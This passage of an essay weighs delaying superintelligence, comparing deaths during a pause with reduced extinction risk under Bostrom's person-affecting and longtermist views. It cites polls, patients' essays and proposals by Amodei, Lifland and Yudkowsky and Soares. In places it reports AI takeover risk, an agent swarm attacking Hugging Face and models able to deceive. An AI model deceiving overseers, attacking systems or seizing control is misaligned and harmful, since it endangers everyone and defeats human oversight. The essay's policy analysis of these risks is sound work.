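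No one held a world referendum on cars, electricity or the internet. Elected governments regulated these technologies, usually after people had started using them, and courts made those who caused harm pay for it. This history counts against demanding a vote on each new AI model. It is less reassuring about a launch that could kill everyone, because no one would be left to write better rules or receive compensation.

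### What people say they want

Häggström predicts that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would respond rudely to being asked. He cites no survey for this. A defender of Bostrom could say that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism.

Opinion polls show unease about AI. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. In a Pew survey quoted in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society, 40% expected it to be bad, 31% expected it to be equally good and bad, and 13% weren't sure. Häggström's 2025 paper cites press reports on American and British polls as signs of a "silent majority" in the West for slowing the race to superintelligence. But someone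 who thinks AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job might still accept some danger in return for another century of health.

Surveys on longer life don't settle the matter either, since Cohen and Langer got very different answers about reaching 100 depending on how they asked.

To study how people judge extinction, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They then asked which difference in badness was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Someone who picks the second difference thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because losing the last fifth of humanity also means losing every later generation.

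Other participants answered a changed version of the question. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it left people unable to have children. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked no catastrophe best and a 100% catastrophe worst.

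| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, spread over the five versions. The last column comes from only 71 people, most of them men. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted.

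This result is weaker support for Bostrom's way of counting than it first seems, because someone can care a great deal about later generations and still not find extinction uniquely bad. Suppose a woman scores the death of everyone alive as a loss of 100, and the loss of all later generations as a further 50. For her, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people is a loss of 80, and going from 80% to 100% adds a loss of 70 (20 plus 50). Because the second loss is smaller than the first, she would join the majority. Yet even a weaker concern for later generations than hers would greatly lower the acceptable risk in Bostrom's basic model.

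The results also suggest that optimistic promises about AI could make people more cautious. Participants were most likely to find extinction uniquely bad when they heard how good the future would otherwise be.

A newer survey of Americans and Chinese, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found more concern for later generations. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said extinction within 100 years would be bad, and under 10% said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

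However, they did not put survival above everything else. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority, but when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, its average position was 5.3, behind health care (2.6), poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

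These figures are about how governments should divide their attention, so the 30% doesn't show how much risk people would accept. But they are some evidence against Häggström's picture of a public that would refuse to accept even a 1% danger, since many participants believed they already faced a larger one and still cared more about hospitals.

None of these surveys included the choice of a much longer life in return for a stated risk that everyone dies. To test Häggström's prediction, researchers would have to ask about that choice directly, and say whether the same medicine might arrive later by a safer route. They would probably need to word the question in several ways. A majority called preventing extinction the highest priority when they considered it alone, but the ranking gave a different result, so one poll with one wording would be weak evidence that humanity consents or refuses.

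### Patients who would rather wait

Some people who might benefit from a cure have said publicly what they want. Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed when she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026). She quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, once her mentor, that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95%, but she still hopes for delays.

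She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, and is "certainly not" confident enough to bet her life on it. An AI can play chess against itself without limit, but researchers have only so much data on cancer and can't experiment freely on patients. She thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have. She would still welcome more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did, but she thinks they are arriving too fast for institutions to manage their other effects. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Fearing bioweapons, the company first stopped it from answering most basic questions about biology, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

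Pierson expects less from AI than Bostrom's model assumes, so her choice is not a clean test of the trade. Someone who expects fast medical progress could agree with her about the dangers and still want to hurry.

James Miller, an economist who had a stroke at 57, expects AI to transform medicine but opposes rapid progress. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, published before Pierson's essay, he explains that the stroke came from a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, where surgery is extremely risky. Each year he has a few per cent chance of another stroke. Radiation might lower that risk over several years, but he leans towards doing nothing because he expects that AI will soon either offer him a much safer treatment or kill everyone. He relies on AI every day to manage his pain, but he believes that building a superintelligence before anyone can align it would probably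 end humanity.

Pierson and Miller both knew a lot about AI before they wrote, and two essayists can't speak for the sick. But they show that a person can urgently need a cure and still not want others to run this risk for her sake. Seliger might have chosen differently, but he was writing about drugs whose dangers he would have faced himself.

### What the builders stand to gain

Häggström fears that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and press on even harder. He also accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a "deniability clause". The paper leaves later generations for future work, so Bostrom can tell critics who call its conclusions reckless that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, because the half on later generations may come too late.

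The charge is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract and writes that the argument "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He also published much of the other half long before, in *Astronomical Waste*. But in the same abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", which a hurried reader could easily take as advice. He may never write the companion analysis, so readers may never see the most important qualification to that advice.

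Bostrom grants that some people may want an early launch for "glory, profit, influence", and that participants in a successful one might get an unusually large share of the rewards, but he doesn't pursue the point. Smith adds the more personal motive that rich and powerful men have always looked for ways to escape death, and a superintelligence might finally provide one. He imagines someone who cares only about himself and has a 25% chance of dying within a decade and a 25% chance of living for ever. If we replace "for ever" with Bostrom's 1,400 years and assume a normal 40 years otherwise, that person can expect about 370 years instead of 40.

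Smith still thinks the fear of worse rivals matters more, and he believes most founders care about humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people will quietly admit they would risk every adult and child on the planet for a small chance of immortality, but they name no one. These accounts give little evidence of how common the motive is.

A cure for ageing would help everybody, so hoping to live longer doesn't set developers apart. Their conflict of interest comes from the fortune and fame, which would go mostly to a founder and a few colleagues. A founder who expects a 25% chance of catastrophe is risking more than eight billion lives besides his own. His wealth might make him more careful, because he already has a comfortable life to lose, but it doesn't make him take other people's lives into account.

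Rivalry can produce the same haste in people who want neither money nor immortality. Häggström writes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, that the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI, and that each new company joined the race to keep AI in better hands. 80,000 Hours reports that rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Häggström accepts that such pressures help explain the companies' behaviour but denies that they excuse it.

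None of this proves that developers underestimate the danger. Amodei's 25% is well above what many outsiders believe, and Smith considers the companies' calls for regulation sincere. But a conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else decide even when the estimates are honest, just as a surgeon who owns shares in an experimental implant shouldn't approve its use. Häggström wants strict regulation, first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and soon afterwards by international treaty. An elected government would have a better claim to decide than a company, but it also has rivals, and Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

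## How do longtermists weigh the two stakes together?

An elected government that took over the decision about when to build advanced AI would still have to choose how much living people should give up to protect people not yet born. Most longtermists care about both groups, but the delays they favour range from a few months to several decades.

### A ten-year delay, counted two ways

If governments delayed superintelligence by ten years, about 620 million people would die in that time, at 170,000 deaths a day. That is 7.6% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Someone who counts only the living should therefore accept the delay only if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by at least about 7.6 percentage points, for example from 25% to 17.4%. *Astronomical Waste* gives an exchange rate between delay and risk under which someone who counts later generations equally, and expects them to keep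 coming for a billion years, should accept the delay for a cut of a millionth of a percentage point.

The table compares the two counts. It uses Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future people, 10¹⁶, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth.

| Fall in AI risk over the ten years | Living people saved from AI, on average | Net effect on the living, after 620 million deaths | Future lives saved, on average |
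| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | −612 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 point | 82 million | −538 million | 100 trillion |
| 5 points | 410 million | −210 million | 500 trillion |
| 10 points | 820 million | +200 million | 1,000 trillion |

The figure of 620 million assumes that the same number of people die each year and that a superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. It also counts every death during the wait as caused by the delay, although some of those people would have died in an AI catastrophe anyway. If an immediate launch carries a 25% risk, allowing for this lowers the threshold from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points. If the risk is 95%, only one in twenty of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch, and the threshold falls to 0.4 points. People who are nearly certain of disaster can therefore favour a long delay without considering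 later generations.

The longtermist threshold is too low because it assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the ten-year delay. Ord's estimates imply that causes other than AI have about a 0.7% chance of ending humanity's future in a decade. If a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers, and the risk from launching it starts at 25%, the delay has to cut that risk by about half a percentage point to break even. This is still only a twelfth of the cut needed for people alive today to break even, but it is half a million times as large as the original threshold.

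### Acting without knowing which view is right

Many people find both ways of counting partly convincing. One way to decide is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. A person gives each view a credence (her probability that it is right), multiplies it by how much is at stake according to that view, and adds up the results.

A delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point loses 538 million lives by the living-only count and gains 100 trillion by the impersonal count. Someone who is 99% confident that only the living count should still choose the delay, because 1% of 100 trillion is a trillion, which is far more than 538 million. Her credence in the impersonal view would have to fall below about one in 186,000 to change that choice. With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the threshold is about one in 19 trillion.

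Weighting by credence therefore gives almost everyone the longtermist answer, even people who are nearly sure that longtermism is wrong. Some opponents of a pause reject any method that makes eight billion living people negligible. The calculation also measures lives in the same unit on both views, but neither theory supplies a common scale. If someone instead adjusted the scales so that the gap between the best and worst options was equally large on both views, the view she found more probable would determine the answer, however many future people there might be.

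A moral parliament doesn't need a common scale. Each view gets seats in proportion to a person's credence in it, and imaginary delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Larger stakes don't give a view more seats, but they affect what its delegates will trade. Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'".

Suppose the person-affecting view has 60 seats, the impersonal view has 40, and a ten-year delay would cut the risk by five percentage points. In a simple vote, the majority rejects the delay because it would mean a net loss of 210 million lives among people alive today. The minority gets nothing, however strongly it cares about the outcome. Some versions of the parliament instead choose the winning proposal by lottery, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the vote. This gives the majority a reason to bargain.

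If safety research achieves most at the beginning, the delegates can find a compromise. Suppose the first two years of delay provide three of the five points of risk reduction. Those two years would lose 124 million lives and save 246 million on average, so both groups prefer a two-year delay to an immediate launch. The other eight years would lose another 496 million lives and save only 164 million. To win the majority's votes for the longer delay, the minority would have to offer a medical programme that prevented two-thirds of deaths during those eight years, which nobody could promise. The parliament would therefore settle on about two years. If ten years of delay cut the risk by ten points, with the benefit spread evenly, both groups would vote for the full ten years.

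Other moral views could change the result. Delegates who believe that nobody may impose this risk without the public's consent would vote for delay whatever the totals, and a few such delegates might be enough to decide the vote.

One of Bostrom's critics argued for giving less weight to the view that counts only people now alive. If every earlier generation had followed that view, they would have staked all their descendants, including us, on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom's basic model does allow such gambles, since under it a 3% chance of another 1,400 years is worth giving up an ordinary lifespan.

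The parliament has no agreed bargaining rules, and changing the rules or the list of options could change the result. It may be most useful for drawing attention to policies that several views can accept, such as a short delay when research is most productive, combined with faster work on specialised medicine.

### From a few months to a generation

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then reflect at length on what kind of future they want before taking any irreversible steps. Doctors could go on curing diseases during the reflection, so only the first stage has to slow medical progress for people alive today. Ord doesn't want humanity to give up advanced technology forever, because that would also lose most of its potential.

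Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date that, according to Bostrom, would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" might eventually guide humanity through the transition. If those people first have to be born and grow up, the ban would last at least a couple of decades. If the risk from launching advanced AI is 95%, even a 25-year ban would benefit people alive today if it cut that risk by about 1.2 percentage points, since most of those who died waiting would have gained nothing from an early launch.

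Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for much less time, although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He changed his mind about speed because AI systems have begun to accelerate the development of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet.

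Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act alone for long. Studying them would have taught researchers little about today's dangers. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to start by placing independent evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits on speed, and finally coordinate with authoritarian governments, all without halting training. Anthropic has committed to the first step.

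About 124 million people, or 1.5% of those now alive, would die during a two-year delay. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Suppose half of that is the chance that everyone dies, and two more years of work would remove a fifth of that half. The delay would then reduce the risk of everyone dying by 2.5 percentage points. On those assumptions, even people who count only the living should support the delay.

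His follow-up essay, published on 30 November 2026, makes more specific proposals, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial of the idea would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. A separate six-week delay to one of Anthropic's large training runs would delay it by only two or three days. These are uncertain results from one group's model, and Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block dangerous systems. But the waiting period alone would provide well under half of the shorter delay he asked for in September.

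Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be too short, because he doubts researchers are that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate a long slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. One plan he favours, from a scenario called AI 2040, would delay superintelligence until that year.

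Waiting until 2040 could lead to a great many deaths or none, depending on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, waiting means a delay of 13 years and about 810 million deaths. If full automation and superintelligence both arrive around Erdil's date, waiting causes no delay.

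The plan would also leave weaker AI in use. *FP! Week In Review #41* notes that the plan projects economic growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% a year through 2037, which the newsletter finds absurd. If growth were nearly that fast, medicine would probably improve quickly too, and many of the 810 million might survive the wait. If the critics are right about the economics, people alive today would have to give up more than the plan suggests.

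The table shows the loss from each delay if medicine did not improve in the meantime. The last column does not adjust for people who would have died in a catastrophe anyway.

| Proposal | Delay | Deaths meanwhile | Fall in AI risk needed, counting only the living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's waiting period, by Lifland's estimate | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 62–124 million | 0.8–1.5 points |
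| The AI 2040 plan, if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027 | 13 years | 810 million | 10 points |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban, if it lasts 25 years | 25 years | 1.6 billion | 19 points |

In Bostrom's person-affecting models, the best option is often a pause of months or a few years after AGI exists, though he does not treat this as his final view. The length is close to Amodei's figure, but Amodei wants to slow down sooner.

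Some people oppose any pause because they think it would gravely harm the living. One of them, replying online to Bostrom's paper, admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would support him, since even a delay that removed that risk completely would save only 31 million people on average, as many as die in six months.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AIs replaced humanity, it would be a disaster for eight billion people, but intelligence that began on Earth could still spread across the universe. The loss would then be no larger than if we counted only people alive today, and longtermists would need the same 7.6 points as everyone else. This argument requires near certainty that the AIs' lives would be worth as much as ours. If there is even a 1% chance that they would be worth nothing,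 the longtermist threshold rises only from a millionth of a point to a ten-thousandth, before allowing for other dangers.

All of these writers could accept that a delay postpones the benefits of superintelligence without destroying them, so long as humanity survives and eventually builds it. But people who die during the wait miss those benefits entirely. The choice between two years and twenty depends as much on what the extra time would achieve as on how dangerous AI is now. Amodei writes in his second essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticises him for asserting this without an argument. Lifland's longer timetable isn't based on a measured rate of safety progress either.

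### Is a clean delay possible?

The calculations so far assume that someone can start and stop a delay at will. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, besides delaying the benefits.

Several arguments about a pause concern its timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes even though nobody paused, later warnings will carry less weight. Patel's debate ran under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

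But waiting until the danger is obvious is also risky. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later. In an interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back, there is a good chance the system, or the methods for making it, would leak or be stolen. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on preventing this. If a thief could launch the system within weeks, the developers would lose the period in which Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive.

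A pause may also fail to stop the work. Developers could move to less careful countries or continue in secret, and an exemption for national security could shift research from companies to armies. An international agreement gives each side a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Lifland proposes seeking a deal with China before the United States has used up its lead, and going back to developing slowly if the deal fails. This limits the damage from failure, but China would also know that refusing the deal will end the American pause.

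Even if everyone stops training new models, faster chips and better algorithms may accumulate. When the pause ends, developers could use them all at once, and AI would improve more abruptly than if nobody had paused. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of Bostrom's conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, computing power is growing by about 240% a year. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would end up with nearly 12 times as much. Growth would probably slow if companies couldn't use the chips for larger training runs, but they would still want chips to run existing models.

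Advocates of a slowdown try to prevent this build-up. Christiano wants to pause progress on algorithms in particular, and Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the infrastructure as well. These measures work only if inspectors can watch research and hardware closely, and Bostrom warns that a strong enough system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. A looser pause, however, risks cheating and a sudden jump afterwards. Longtermists have particular reason to fear a concentration of power, because a regime that used the controls to entrench itself might deprive later generations of most of their future.

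Other failures come from politics and the economy. Badly designed rules could fill companies' time with paperwork that makes nobody safer. A recession could make people more hostile to each other, and campaigning could turn some supporters violent or lead the industry to play down the danger. Amodei's embedded evaluators address the paperwork problem, since they would see how a company actually trains its models, but they could do little about a recession. Even a failed campaign can do some good, and Bostrom mentions that governments might pay for more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

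He thinks a pause is least likely to cause these problems if the leading company makes it voluntarily. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates the current lead at only a few months. A ten-year delay would require an agreement between governments, almost certainly including those of the US and China, and that carries more of the risks on his list. As a middle option, he suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. That might provide the year or two Amodei wants, but hardly the many years Lifland considers necessary.

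### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that governments could keep extending it. For longtermists, a ban that never ended would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could not realise most of its potential without superintelligence. The table uses the ten-year delay again, with an initial risk of 25%, on the assumption that a permanent ban would lose nearly everything either group hoped for. To keep the comparison simple, it leaves out dangers from other technologies and the ordinary years people live while they wait.

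| Chance that the ban becomes permanent | Fall in AI risk needed for later generations | Fall needed for people alive now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About a millionth of a point | 6.2 points |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 7 points |
| 10% | 8.3 points | 15 points |

The gap between the two groups stays at more than six points, but the longtermist threshold is no longer negligible. If the chance of permanence is 10%, the longtermist threshold is over half the threshold for people alive now. Longtermists can't justify a risky ban by pointing to a millionth of a percentage point of added safety, because they too need the ban to make AI substantially safer.

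*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a blog post about Bostrom's earlier, similar warnings, puts the chance of a permanent pause between 1% and 10%, provided that AGI isn't too hard to build and civilisation survives for a few decades. The estimate is low because getting everyone to stop and keeping them stopped indefinitely both seem extremely difficult. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replies in the same post that people worried about extinction don't want humanity to give up AGI forever. He accepts that humanity might wait too long, but thinks building it too soon is a far greater danger.

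Bostrom worries that young, healthy decision-makers would keep putting off a launch. A commenter in the forum thread *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* expects politicians to rush instead, because old people already dominate Western politics and have more reason to hurry. Neither offers evidence of how much politicians' own life expectancy affects their decisions.

Another commenter, responding to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, argues that people who wait too long have a thousand years to correct the mistake, whereas extinction cannot be corrected. This is a strong argument for later generations, because a thousand years is a millionth of a billion-year future, but it offers very little to people alive today, since nearly all of them would die before even a century-long ban ended.

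A treaty could reassure people alive today by expiring on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. But the date might arrive before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. Lifland would keep dangerous systems off limits until researchers were highly confident that they could make them safe. Bostrom accepts that rules based on safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could define the standards precisely enough.
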